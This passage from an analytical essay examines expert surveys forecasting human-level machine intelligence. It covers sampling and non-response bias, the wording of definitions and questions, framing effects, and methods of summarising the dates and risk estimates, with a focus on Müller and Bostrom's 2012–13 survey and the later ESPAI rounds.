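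In Müller and Bostrom's survey the gap was smaller. The AGI group's median for an even chance of HLMI was 2040, compared with 2048 for the PT-AI group and 2050 for both the EETN and TOP100 groups. Including the AGI group, 72 people from one conference, lowered the pooled median to 2040. Without them it would have been between 2048 and 2050, because the median of a pooled sample can't lie outside the range of its groups' medians.

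AI Impacts notes that if optimists go into AGI research and pessimists into other areas of AI, a survey that gives each group its proper weight will still get the right average for AI as a whole. The average is biased when one group supplies too many of the answers. AGI researchers were a small minority of the field in 2012, but they belonged to the group that supplied 42% of the survey's answers. Weighting the areas of AI properly would still not correct for the optimism that brought people into AI in the first place. To gauge that optimism, AI Impacts had only six predictions from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. Their median was 2101, fifty years later than the median for AI researchers outside AGI.

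But an early date can still be unbiased. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, gives two other explanations for the gap. AGI researchers may be too hopeful about their own projects, as people usually are when they plan their work. Or they may be right, because they are close enough to the research to see what is coming before everyone else does. Their answers made the pooled median ten years earlier. That shift is an improvement if they know more than other researchers, in which case readers should trust them more, and an error if they are merely hopeful or the field attracted them because they were hopeful.

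Grace tried to use the shapes of the curves to tell the explanations apart. Excessive hope about one's own work might shorten every forecast by the same proportion. Self-selection would make the AGI researchers' forecasts look like the earlier forecasts from the wider field, while superior knowledge might produce a narrower range of dates. She found that all three would produce similar graphs and roughly fit the data, though she found it hard to imagine that self-selection played no part. About 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher, which could be because optimists joined the field or because AGI researchers had noticed something others had missed. AI Impacts therefore treats the gap of about two decades as a likely upper limit on the effect of self-selection, not as an estimate of the bias.

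A later result counts slightly against the idea that expertise leads people to predict earlier dates. In their 2023 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues found no significant relationship between the date people gave for HLMI and either their time in the field or their number of citations. But each comparison involved only a couple of hundred people, whose answers varied widely, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Years in machine learning also don't necessarily give someone special insight into general intelligence. A better test would ask students for their predictions before they choose a specialty and again some years later. If those who went on to research AGI were already more optimistic as students, that would point to self-selection, whereas optimism that developed later would point to something they had learned or to hope about their own projects.

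### How a later survey dealt with non-response

Grace and colleagues did much more than Müller and Bostrom to limit non-response bias in that same survey, the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), but only 15% of the people they reached responded.

Müller and Bostrom tested for bias mainly by offering money. They set aside two pilot groups, each with 5% of their addresses, and offered $50 to one and nothing to the other. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. The idea is that $50 appeals to people whatever they think about AI, while an unpaid invitation appeals mainly to people interested in the subject.

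They also revealed as little as possible in advance, describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and spreading the questions over many pages. Of the 3,270 people who opened the survey, 492 (15%) left without answering anything. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods that Grace wrote in 2025, points out that these people could have seen three pages at most, and that only the third mentions human extinction. Almost everyone who began the survey finished it, so few people can have quit in protest at a question. In 2012, by contrast, people who objected to the questions could read the whole form before deciding whether to answer.

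The disguise was far from perfect, because the emails included the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier rounds that had attracted a lot of publicity. Grace reports that in 2022 she tried different logos, including those of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, and that the response rate before reminders stayed at 8 or 9%. She concedes that this was not a careful experiment. The result suggests that the institute's name on the 2012 questionnaire may have done little harm, but a logo reveals much less than a book title with "Dangers" in it.

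Grace and colleagues then compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, using public information about them. People working in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents. Women responded at about 66% of the average rate and people from Asia at 84%. These differences would bias the results only if the groups also held different opinions, and mostly they did not. The main exception was that respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. They made up 39% of those who answered the question and would have made up about 46% if they had responded at the average rate. Correcting for this would bring the average date forward by less than a year.

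AI Impacts ran a more telling check on the risk figures. If people worried about AI had been overrepresented in the survey, leaving them out should have changed the results. AI Impacts therefore looked only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These people were unlikely to have taken part because they felt strongly about the subject. Their median probability of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. Müller and Bostrom could have made a similar comparison, since they had asked respondents to rate their own expertise on their survey's questions, but their chapter gives only the average rating.

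None of this shows what the other 85% think. By Manski's rule, the ESPAI answers alone put no limits on the median for everyone invited, whereas the AGI group's answers in 2012 did limit the median for that group. Grace used the same kind of worst-case reasoning for the few people who dropped out partway, and showed that the median would still be 5% even if they had all been the least worried. She couldn't do this for the people who never started. To generalise to them, one has to assume that they resemble respondents of the same sex, region and career stage, though an eminent professor who refuses on principle may match one who replies on all three. Manski points out that data with missing answers can never refute an assumption of this kind.

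Some people still refuse on principle. In the 2024 round, AI Impacts gave people a link where they could say why they were declining. Only 12 used it. Two of them, unlike Dreyfus, wanted to prevent what the results might lead to: advocacy for slowing AI progress, and attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. People who object on these grounds probably worry less than others about long-term risks, so their absence may raise the survey's risk figures a little, though two answers are too few to show how much.

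AI Impacts accepts that non-response bias is hard to eliminate and suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether their answers differ. A surveyor could make this offer to a random sample of the people who hadn't replied. Müller and Bostrom sent personal emails to such a sample of 28 people and got three answers. Offering each of them $500 would have cost at most $14,000, compared with the roughly $100,000 that AI Impacts spent on payments, and might have persuaded enough of them to reply to make the comparison worthwhile.

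## Wording the questions

Müller and Bostrom wanted as many people as possible to reply, so they asked only four questions about the future, with simple choices and very little explanation. They also phrased the questions so that readers could compare the answers with those of earlier surveys. Sandberg and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, helped with the wording. Müller and Bostrom report that a number of respondents used the comment box to remark on how hard it is to write good questions on this subject, and that far fewer mentioned the difficulty of predicting.

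### Why the definition is about jobs

The form opened with the definition of HLMI, on which all four questions depend. Müller and Bostrom needed a level of ability at which machines might overtake people or contribute significantly to research. The obvious name was "human-level intelligence", but they found this notion elusive and knew it put some people off. Talk of a human "level" also seems to require measuring intelligence on a single scale, and they doubted that anyone can do this.

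Müller and Bostrom therefore coined a term, HLMI, that had no supporters or opponents yet, and defined it by what a machine can do. Respondents didn't have to decide whether the machine would understand anything or be conscious, questions that would have distracted the philosophers from Thessaloniki. Müller and Bostrom thought HLMI would very likely also be able to pass the classic Turing test, in which a machine must convince a judge in a written conversation that it is human.

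### Hard cases for the definition

The survey defined HLMI as machine intelligence that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Careful respondents could disagree about whether a system meets this definition if it falls between a chess program, which clearly does not, and a machine that can do nearly everybody's job, which clearly does.

Müller and Bostrom wrote that, in hindsight, it might have been better to say what they meant by "most", and whether they were counting professions or the professions in which most people work. Suppose an economy has 100 professions and 1,000 workers, and the 20 largest professions employ 700 of them. A machine that can do only the 80 smaller professions qualifies if one counts professions, but not if one counts workers, because it could replace just 30% of them. The reverse is true of a machine that can do only the 20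 largest. Two respondents with the same expectations about the future could therefore give different dates if they read "most" differently.

"Most" can also mean anything from 51% to nearly all. In their 2018 survey, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI systems would be able to do 50%, 90% and 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, at or above the level of a typical human. The median answers for an even chance were 10, 25 and 50 years. The gaps may be somewhat exaggerated, because each respondent answered for all three percentages in ascending order, and someone who has just written "10 years" for 50% will naturally write a larger number for 90%. Still, the 40-year spread is larger than the difference between any two groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

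The words "one that can" in their definition also suggest a single system. A translation program, a diagnostic program and a few hundred others might together cover most professions without any of them being HLMI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also asked about this distinction. For 90% of tasks, the median was 25 years for a collection of narrow systems and 32.5 years for one broadly capable system. For 99% of tasks, it was 50 years in both cases.

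One expert, who eventually agreed to respond, wrote to Müller and Bostrom about being unable to say what a "typical human" was. The objection has merit, because a typical human can't perform surgery, so on a literal reading a machine that can't either is already as good at it. Müller and Bostrom surely meant a typical surgeon. In a 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues fixed this by asking when machines would collectively be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks "better than the median human paid to do that task".

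It is less clear how the definition applies to physical work. A program might know everything about plumbing and still be unable to fix a pipe, and Müller and Bostrom didn't say whether HLMI has to include a robot. Many respondents may have been thinking of mental work, since only 4% ticked robotics as one of the most promising approaches, although 35% ticked "embodied systems". The word "profession" adds to the doubt because it can mean any job or only those that require long training, such as law and medicine.

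The definition has no condition about cost. A machine that did a lawyer's work for ten times a lawyer's fee would qualify. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the report on the first ESPAI survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) deliberately made Müller and Bostrom's definition more demanding. Their version applies when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They pointed out that, other things being equal, surveys with easier definitions should produce earlier dates.

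By 2023 the ESPAI team had added instructions telling respondents to ignore work for which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". Müller and Bostrom's "can carry out" also refers to ability, so HLMI could exist even if every employer kept its human staff. But they asked when HLMI would exist, so it would not be enough for laboratories to know how to build it if they all chose not to.

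| Survey | How much work | Compared with whom | Cheaper than people? | One system or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | Most professions | A typical human | Not required | Apparently one |
| ESPAI, 2016 and 2023 | Every task | Human workers | Required | "Machines" |
| Three AI conferences, 2018 | 50%, 90% or 99% of paid tasks | A typical human | Not required | Asked both ways |
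| Machine-learning authors, 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | The median person paid to do the task | Not required | Many together |

Respondents may not read definitions this closely. Zhang and colleagues' definition is easier to satisfy than the ESPAI one, so it should have given an earlier date, but the date for an even chance was 2060, compared with 2058 in the 2016 survey when they analysed both the same way. Either researchers had become more cautious between the surveys, or many of them were answering a vaguer question about human-level AI in both years. Slight evidence for growing caution comes from 49 people who had answered the original 2016 question and answered it again for Zhang and colleagues. Their date moved from 2062 to 2076, though a change of that size could be chance in so small a group. If respondents do mostly ignore the details, the ambiguities in Müller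 and Bostrom's definition did less harm than one would expect, but a more precise definition would not have helped much either.

### The opening question

The first question asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to HLMI. Respondents could tick any number of 17 entries, from artificial neural networks and faster hardware to methods not yet discovered. Müller and Bostrom cared little about the particular entries, which they called an eclectic mix. They mainly wanted to get respondents thinking about what HLMI would require before they named a date, in the hope of better predictions. They also checked whether people who favoured a certain approach expected HLMI sooner or later than others, and found no relevant correlations.

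Nobody can tell whether the priming worked, because every respondent saw this question first. Thinking about the necessary parts might make HLMI seem further off, or the long list of promising methods might make it seem closer. Much heavier priming in a later survey had no obvious effect in one direction. Walsh used Müller and Bostrom's definition but first had people judge whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation. His experts then gave median dates of 2061 and 2065 for an even chance of HLMI. His non-experts did the same exercise and gave 2039, so it evidently doesn't push everyone's date back.

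In the opening question, about 30 respondents ticked the last entry, that no method will ever contribute to HLMI, yet only seven ticked "never" for the 50% date. Most of the 30 must have either skipped the 50% date or given a year despite answering that no method would contribute. Perhaps they took the entry to mean that no single method would be enough.

### The date question

For the second question, respondents had to assume that human scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist.

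The assumption spares AI researchers from forecasting wars and pandemics, about which they know no more than anyone else. It also makes 2040 a conditional date. Someone who expected a one in five chance of a disaster that would stop research for decades should give a later date without the assumption. The phrase is also rather vague, since a respondent could reasonably wonder whether a collapse in funding or an international ban on AI research would count as a disruption. Sandberg and Bostrom's survey at a 2011 conference had ruled out only a global catastrophe that halted progress.

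The three probabilities also came from that 2011 survey, which made the results easy to compare. Asking for three dates instead of one shows how certain each person is. Someone who answers 2022, 2040 and 2075 is much less certain than someone who answers 2035, 2040 and 2045, although both give 2040 as the year for an even chance. Each set of answers gives three points on a curve of how that person's probability of HLMI rises over time.

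For each answer, respondents chose a year from a menu of 2,989 entries, running from 2012 to 5000. A menu this long gave them little hint of which dates the surveyor considered reasonable. Walsh offered only 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never", and had to interpolate between these dates to estimate his medians. In Etzioni's 2016 poll, the longest option short of "never" was "more than 25 years", which covered both 2045 and 2500.

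A menu of years also prevents some mistakes. In the 2023 ESPAI survey, people typed their answers, and some entered a calendar year instead of a number of years. Grace and colleagues could correct those answers, but they had to discard answers from 206 participants who gave lower probabilities for later dates. The probability that an event has happened by a given date can't fall as the date gets later. A menu doesn't prevent this second mistake, because a respondent can still choose an earlier year for 90% than for 50%.

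The "never" box under each probability is easy to misread. Ticking it under 90% means that the probability of HLMI will never reach 90%, not that HLMI will never exist. A person who thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody will eventually build HLMI would name years for 10% and 50% and tick "never" for 90%. This is probably why 28 people ticked the box for 90% and seven for 50%, but only two for 10%, which means that the chance of HLMI will always stay below one in ten.

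### The questions about what follows HLMI

In the third question, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point. They gave the probability that within 2 years, and within 30 years, of that point there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of any human in most professions". Because of the assumption, even people who had ticked "never" could answer.

Müller and Bostrom used the word "superintelligence" when they reported the results, but not in this question. Their threshold is lower than the one in Bostrom's book, which defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A machine far better than anyone at 60% of professions and very bad at the rest would meet the survey's standard but not the book's.

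Müller and Bostrom don't explain why they chose 2 and 30 years, but they treated the 2-year answer as the probability of a "fast takeoff". In a fast takeoff, machines able to do research could design better machines, which could design still better ones, so that progress would suddenly accelerate. The 30-year answer also covers slower routes. Müller and Bostrom switched here from a fixed-probability question to a fixed-year one, naming the periods and asking for probabilities. The two kinds of question tend to produce different answers, so it is risky to add the 30 years to the second question's 2040 and infer superintelligence by 2070.

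The fourth question again assumed HLMI and asked about its overall long-run impact on humanity. Respondents divided 100% among five outcomes: "extremely good", "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The form showed the running total in red until it reached 100% and then in green. The fixed total stops people from giving 60% to a good outcome and 60% to a bad one, as they might if asked about each separately. But the choice of categories may influence the answers. For example, a respondent with no opinion who spread the 100% evenly would put 40% on the two bad outcomes combined.

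The labels are also uneven, because only the worst outcome has an explanation in brackets, and it reads like a definition. A war that killed a billion people would be extremely bad by any ordinary standard, but humanity could recover from it, so some respondents may have put it under "on balance bad". The ESPAI surveys instead gave rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of the best outcome and human extinction as an example of the worst.

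Whole percentages are also too coarse for small risks, since a person who put the chance of catastrophe at one in a thousand had to enter either 0% or 1%. Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million between versions of the question. The estimates were much lower when the question included example odds of rare events.

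AI researchers' answers have varied less with the wording. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked different respondents one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% put the chance at 10% or more. The share was highest, at 51%, for the version that was only about humans failing to control AI. It was 47% for the version that covered every way AI might cause such a disaster, although the broader event can't be less likely than the narrower one. That difference could be due to chance.

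### HLMI in the question, superintelligence in the summary

In the fourth question, Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume only that HLMI would exist. But they published the results under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", and in their abstract and conclusions they also treated the risk figure as a judgement about superintelligence.

The chance of a bad outcome given HLMI can differ a lot from the chance given superintelligence. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will ever follow HLMI, and puts the chance of a bad outcome at 50% if it does and 10% if it doesn't. That person's answer to the fourth question should be 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%. The summary would report this as a 30% risk from superintelligence, though the person puts that risk at 50%.

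Müller and Bostrom asked about the long-run impact of HLMI directly after a question about far more capable machines, so many respondents probably had superintelligence in mind. The mismatch between HLMI and superintelligence matters least for the AGI group, whose median probability of superintelligence within 30 years was 90%. For the most cited authors it was 50%, so their answers about the impact of HLMI are a poor guide to what they thought of superintelligence. A fifth question asking respondents to assume that superintelligence exists would have resolved this.

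### How much the wording moves the date

Müller and Bostrom gave everyone the same questions, so their data can't show how much the wording mattered, but the ESPAI surveys can. In 2023 Grace and colleagues randomly gave half of their respondents fixed-probability questions like Müller and Bostrom's, and the other half fixed-year questions, which asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years. The two forms are logically equivalent, since someone who gives 2040 as the year for a 50% chance should answer 50% when asked about 2040. But the fixed-probability group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the fixed-year group put it 34 years away.

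These figures come from curves that Grace and colleagues fitted to each person's answers, but the gap is also visible in the raw answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reports that the median respondent to the fixed-probability questions expected a 50% chance of HLMI in 20 years. People asked directly about 20 years gave a median probability of 30%, and the median reached 50% only for 40 years.

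The fixed-probability form has led to earlier predicted dates each time. In the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues found this effect in all their prediction questions, and their regression implies that the form shortened the predicted time to HLMI by about 29%. Zhang and colleagues put the reduction at 57% in 2019. Nobody has shown which form gives more accurate predictions, so the ESPAI researchers average the two.

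An even larger gap appeared when Grace and colleagues asked about occupations instead of tasks. In 2023 the date for an even chance was 2047 when they asked about every task, and 2116 when they asked other respondents about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The gap has been more than 60 years in all three surveys, even though an occupation seems to be a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

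The change from "tasks" to "occupations" may not explain all of the difference, because the two sets of questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to predict when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of the hardest job to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. The year 2116 also comes partly from curve fitting. It was 93 years away, but the fixed-year questions about occupations stopped at 50 years, for which the median probability was 10%.

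Müller and Bostrom asked about most "professions", while ESPAI asked about all occupations. The last few occupations to be automated may account for much of the delay in the ESPAI answers, so asking about tasks would not necessarily have made Müller and Bostrom's date decades earlier.

### What a single form can show, and how to split the sample

Müller and Bostrom asked for dates only in the fixed-probability form, which has given earlier dates than the fixed-year form in every ESPAI survey. Their median of 2040 was 28 years away in 2012. If their wording shortened that time by 29%, as in the 2016 survey, the fixed-year form would have given about 2051. With the 57% reduction of 2019 it would have given about 2077, and with the 50% reduction of 2023, about 2068. These dates are illustrations, since the later surveys asked different people and used different definitions. But they suggest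 that the choice of form could have changed the headline date more than the choice of experts did, since the medians of the four groups were ten years apart.

This casts doubt on the 2040 date, though it could still be right, because the fixed-year form may be the misleading one. Comparisons between answers to the same form of question are still valid. The AGI group still expected HLMI earlier than the others, and repeating the same questionnaire could still show whether opinion had changed. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends so heavily on the question, though he prefers to combine the different versions into one estimate.

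Splitting the sample would have taken Müller and Bostrom almost no extra work. They had sent personal links to three of their four groups, so they could have given a random half of each group a fixed-year version, naming 2022, 2032 and 2062, for example. Without randomising within each group, one version could by chance go to more AGI researchers. Each person should get the same version throughout, as in the ESPAI surveys, to avoid confusion. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) used a similar split on another topic, with about 250 to 270 AI researchers answering each version and a sample of the public divided the same way.

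A surveyor can then compare the two halves without fitting any curves. If the two forms of the question are equivalent, the share of people in one half who name 2032 or earlier as their 50% date should equal the share in the other half who give 2032 a probability of at least 50%. In the 2023 ESPAI answers about retail salespeople, according to Adamczewski, about 85% of the fixed-probability group named 2043 or earlier as their 50% date, but only about half of the fixed-year group gave 2043 a probability of at least 50%.

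Even 170 responses would have been enough to detect an effect that large. In the 2016 regression, which included roughly 260 people, the framing effect had a standard error of 0.17 on a natural-log scale. With 170 people, the standard error would be about 0.21. A doubling of the time to HLMI is 0.69 on that scale, more than three standard errors. But the effect of 0.34 that Grace and colleagues found in 2016 would more likely than not have been missed.

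The survey can also test a second choice of wording with the same respondents. Within each group that gets the same form of the date question, half might read "more than half of all professions" and the other half "more than 90%". That makes four versions with about 42 people each, but all 170 answers still count in both comparisons. The versions should differ in nothing else. The ESPAI researchers changed several things at once between their questions about tasks and occupations, and after three surveys they still can't say what causes the gap of about 70 years.

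## Turning the answers into dates

Each respondent could name three years for HLMI, one for each probability. Müller and Bostrom published the median, mean and standard deviation of the years given for each probability, both within each group and across all responses. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around their mean.

### The dates by group

| Group (replies) | 10%: median | 10%: mean | 50%: median | 50%: mean | 90%: median | 90%: mean |
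|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI (43) | 2023 | 2043 | 2048 | 2092 | 2080 | 2247 |
| AGI (72) | 2022 | 2033 | 2040 | 2073 | 2065 | 2130 |
| EETN (26) | 2020 | 2033 | 2050 | 2097 | 2093 | 2292 |
| TOP100 (29) | 2024 | 2034 | 2050 | 2072 | 2070 | 2168 |
| All (170) | 2022 | 2036 | 2040 | 2081 | 2075 | 2183 |

The group medians are only four years apart for a 10% chance but 28 years apart for a 90% chance. The EETN group had both the earliest 10% date and the latest 90% date, 73 years apart, so its members were probably the least certain. The same distance is 43 years for the AGI group and 46 for the TOP100 group. (AI Impacts put the pooled medians in the TOP100 row of its summary by mistake, so anyone who takes the figures from there will think that the most cited authors gave 2040, not 2050.)

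No row of the table is one person's forecast. The respondent who gave the median date for 10% may not have given the median date for 90%, and perhaps nobody gave all three of the dates 2022, 2040 and 2075.

The pooled mean is later than the pooled median by 14 years at 10% probability, 41 years at 50% and 108 years at 90%. Müller and Bostrom point out that outliers could only be late. On their menu of years, an answer could be at most 28 years earlier than 2040, the pooled median for 50%, but up to 2,960 years later.

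The standard deviations limit how extreme the answers can have been. No number in a list of *n* numbers can be more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations from the mean. The AGI group's 50% dates had a standard deviation of 144 years, so none can be more than 144 × √71, or about 1,210, years from their mean. The limits for the other groups are tighter, so nobody can have put the 50% date much later than 3290. The 90% dates were more scattered, with a standard deviation of 675 years in the EETN group. That group was so small that a single answer of 5000 would raise its mean by more than a century.

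The median keeps such answers from dominating the result, but it also hides real opinions. Müller and Bostrom could have shown the spread by printing the quartiles, the dates that cut off the earliest and latest quarters of the answers. They did chart the share of respondents who had reached each level of confidence by each year up to 2300, but they didn't print the numbers behind the chart.

### How the pooled median came to be 2040

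Three of the four groups had medians of 2048 or 2050, yet the pooled median is the same as the AGI group's. This is possible because the pooled median is the middle value of all the replies combined, not an average of the group medians. Averaging the four medians, weighted by replies, would give 2045.

The pooled median depends on how many people in each group named a year up to 2040. Suppose everyone gave a date, and in the AGI group 30 people chose a year before 2040, 12 chose 2040 and 30 chose a later year. Suppose the numbers among the other 98 people were 37, 8 and 53. Only 45 of those 98 named 2040 or earlier, so their median is later, and it could easily be 2050 if few of them chose a year in the 2040s. But the combined list of 170 has 67 answers before 2040 and 20 at 2040, so its median, between the 85th and 86th answers, is 2040. Bunching like this is likely because people tend to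 choose round numbers.

In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom give the date for an even chance as "around 2040-2050". They don't explain the range, but it matches the spread of the four group medians and fairly shows that the date depends on which experts one asks. For the 90% date, however, they give only 2075, although the group medians run from 2065 to 2093. A reader could also mistake 2040–2050 for the experts' margin of uncertainty, which was much wider. In the pooled medians, the 10% and 90% dates are 53 years apart.

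### The AGI conference and the most cited authors

The AGI and TOP100 groups are the most useful pair to compare, since one was recruited at a meeting of enthusiasts and the other from a citation ranking. Their median dates differ by two years at 10%, ten years at 50% and five years at 90%. Their mean 50% dates are only a year apart, at 2073 for AGI and 2072 for TOP100. Recruiting at an AGI conference therefore seems to have changed the dates only modestly, even though that conference supplied 42% of the responses.

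The medians are better evidence for this than the means. The standard error of a mean, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, is about 17 years for the AGI group and 20 for the TOP100 group. The difference between the two means has a standard error of about 27 years, so the match between 2073 and 2072 is largely luck. With only 29 answers from the most cited authors, some of the ten-year gap between the medians could be luck too.

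Counting from 2012, the AGI group expected an even chance of HLMI within 28 years, and the most cited authors within 38. The ten-year difference made the AGI group's wait about a quarter shorter.

### The people who answered "never"

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers (two at 10%, seven at 50% and 28 at 90%) out of both the medians and the means. The median of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI therefore covers only the respondents who thought the chance would reach 50% at some point.

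A median can include answers of "never" because it only requires putting the answers in order, and "never" comes after every year. A mean can't include them because "never" isn't a number. If all 170 people answered, the median lies between the 85th and 86th answers. For the 50% date, 163 people named a year, so the median is at about the 52nd percentile of the dated answers. For the 90% date, only 142 named a year, so the median is at the 60th percentile. For the 10% date, it stays close to the 50th.

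Converting these percentiles into years requires an assumption about how the answers were spread. A lognormal curve, which has a long right tail, is a reasonable choice. Fitting one to the published medians and means moves the 50% date from 2040 to about 2042 and the 90% date from 2075 to about 2100. The real answers were more clustered than any smooth curve, so the 50% date might not have moved at all, but the 90% date almost certainly would have moved later, and 2075 is too early as a summary of what all the respondents thought.

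If "never" were counted as 5000, the last year on the menu, the mean 50% date would rise from 2081 to 2201, and the mean 90% date from 2183 to 2647. Both new figures would depend almost entirely on where the menu happened to end, so the mean is unsuitable here.

The published means are also some evidence of who ticked the box. Weighting the four groups' mean 90% dates by their numbers of replies gives 2191, but the pooled mean is 2183. This is probably because the people missing from the 90% list came disproportionately from PT-AI and EETN, the two groups with the latest means. If so, the medians of those two groups are too early by more than the pooled median is, and the groups disagreed more about the 90% date than the table shows.

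One respondent, J. Mark Bishop, wrote in PT-AI's collection of comments that machines might match people in separate, tightly defined professions. But he thought that mastering most professions at once would take a kind of overall understanding that he couldn't seriously imagine in an algorithm. He said this forced him to answer "never" to the date question and zero to the question about superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom would have left his "never" out of their averages but kept his zero, so the dates and the superintelligence figures describe slightly different sets of people.

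### From HLMI to superintelligence

For the third question, respondents gave the probability of superintelligence within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of how long after HLMI that probability reaches 50%, based on a straight line between each group's two medians.

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years | Even chance after about |
|---|---|---|---|
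| PT-AI | 10% | 60% | 24 years |
| AGI | 15% | 90% | 15 years |
| EETN | 5% | 55% | 27 years |
| TOP100 | 5% | 50% | 30 years |
| All | 10% | 75% | 19 years |

The AGI group differed from the others much more on this question than on the dates. Its median probability that superintelligence would follow HLMI within 30 years was 90%, compared with 50% among the most cited authors. The pooled median of 75% is well above that of every group except AGI, so the make-up of the sample strongly affected the result.

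Opinions also varied widely within the sample. The mean for 30 years was 62%, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have had a standard deviation of only 29, so many people must have given answers near one end or the other. A zero could mean that the respondent expected progress to stop at the human level, or that they rejected the assumption that HLMI will exist. Tom Ziemke, another respondent, objected that the form made people who don't believe in HLMI assume that it will exist, and asked whether this wouldn't make their answers very hard to interpret.

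According to the abstract, experts expect the step to superintelligence to take "less than 30 years". If "expect" means "think more likely than not", this is true of the pooled median of 75%, barely true of the EETN group, and not true of the most cited authors, whose median was exactly 50%. The phrase also leaves out the remaining 25% probability in the pooled result that the step takes longer or never happens. Müller and Bostrom are more careful in their conclusion, where they give a probability for each of the two periods.

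Later surveys suggest that 75% was high for AI researchers in general. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents in each ESPAI survey nearly the same question. The median for 2 years was 10% in every survey. For 30 years it was 50% in 2016 and 60% in 2022 and 2023, much closer to the answers of the EETN and TOP100 groups than to those of the AGI group. The stricter ESPAI definition of HLMI should, if anything, have made these figures higher, because machines that meet it have less far to go before they are vastly better than people.

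Müller and Bostrom also concluded that the experts thought superintelligence likely to come "in a few decades". To test this, one can treat the pooled medians as one person's beliefs and draw straight lines between the known points. This person sees a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040. Superintelligence would then have at least 30 years to follow by 2070, and a 75% chance of doing so, which contributes 0.50 × 75% = 37.5%. There is a further 34% chance that HLMI arrives between 2040 and 2070, which would leave superintelligence between 0 and 30 years to follow. Its chance of doing so averages about 40%, which adds another 14%. The total chance of superintelligence by 2070, nearly six decades after the survey, is therefore about 51%.

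The same calculation gives about 68% for the AGI group and about 31% for the most cited authors. The method is crude and mixes two forms of question, but it shows how differences that look small in the dates can become large in the probabilities. The two groups' dates for HLMI were only ten years apart, yet the AGI group apparently thought superintelligence by 2070 was about twice as likely as the most cited authors did.

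### Other ways to combine forecasts

A sounder method is to work out a curve for each person, showing how that person's probability of HLMI rises over time, and then combine the curves. This can be done by fixing a probability and combining the years people gave for it, as Müller and Bostrom did, or by fixing a year and combining people's probabilities for it. Adamczewski compared the options in his 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI data.

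Averaging the years works badly. The ESPAI form had no upper limit, and for a 50% chance of HLMI the median answer was 20 years but the mean was 1,310. For a 90% chance, the median was 50 years and the mean was about 457,000. Müller and Bostrom's means look more sensible, partly because their menu ended at 5000 and people could tick "never" instead of giving a very large number.

Averaging the probabilities avoids this, since every answer must lie between 0% and 100%. Suppose five people give HLMI a 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 90% chance by 2050. The mean is 41% and the median is 20%. For 2100, they give 20%, 40%, 90%, 99% and 100%, with a mean of about 70% and a median of 90%. Adamczewski found the same pattern for every milestone he plotted. The median starts below the mean and later overtakes it, so it concentrates the probability in fewer years. The mean reflects more of the disagreement, because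 the doubters' low probabilities hold it down even at dates for which most people are nearly certain.

With the median, both directions give the same result. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem but had not seen a proof. It is easy to show for an odd number of people with steadily rising curves. A person's 50% date is 2040 or earlier exactly when that person gives HLMI at least a 50% chance by 2040, so counting people by their dates is the same as counting them by their probabilities. Müller and Bostrom's result therefore also means that about half of the people who gave a date gave HLMI at least a 50% chance by 2040.

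Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. They convert each probability into odds, multiply the odds together, take the root and convert the result back into a probability. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds gives about 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to about 5%, but the geometric result falls to about 1%. The extra weight helps if that person had good reason to say 0.1%, and hurts if they were merely overconfident. Adamczewski couldn't use this method because many respondents had answered 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the combined result zero.

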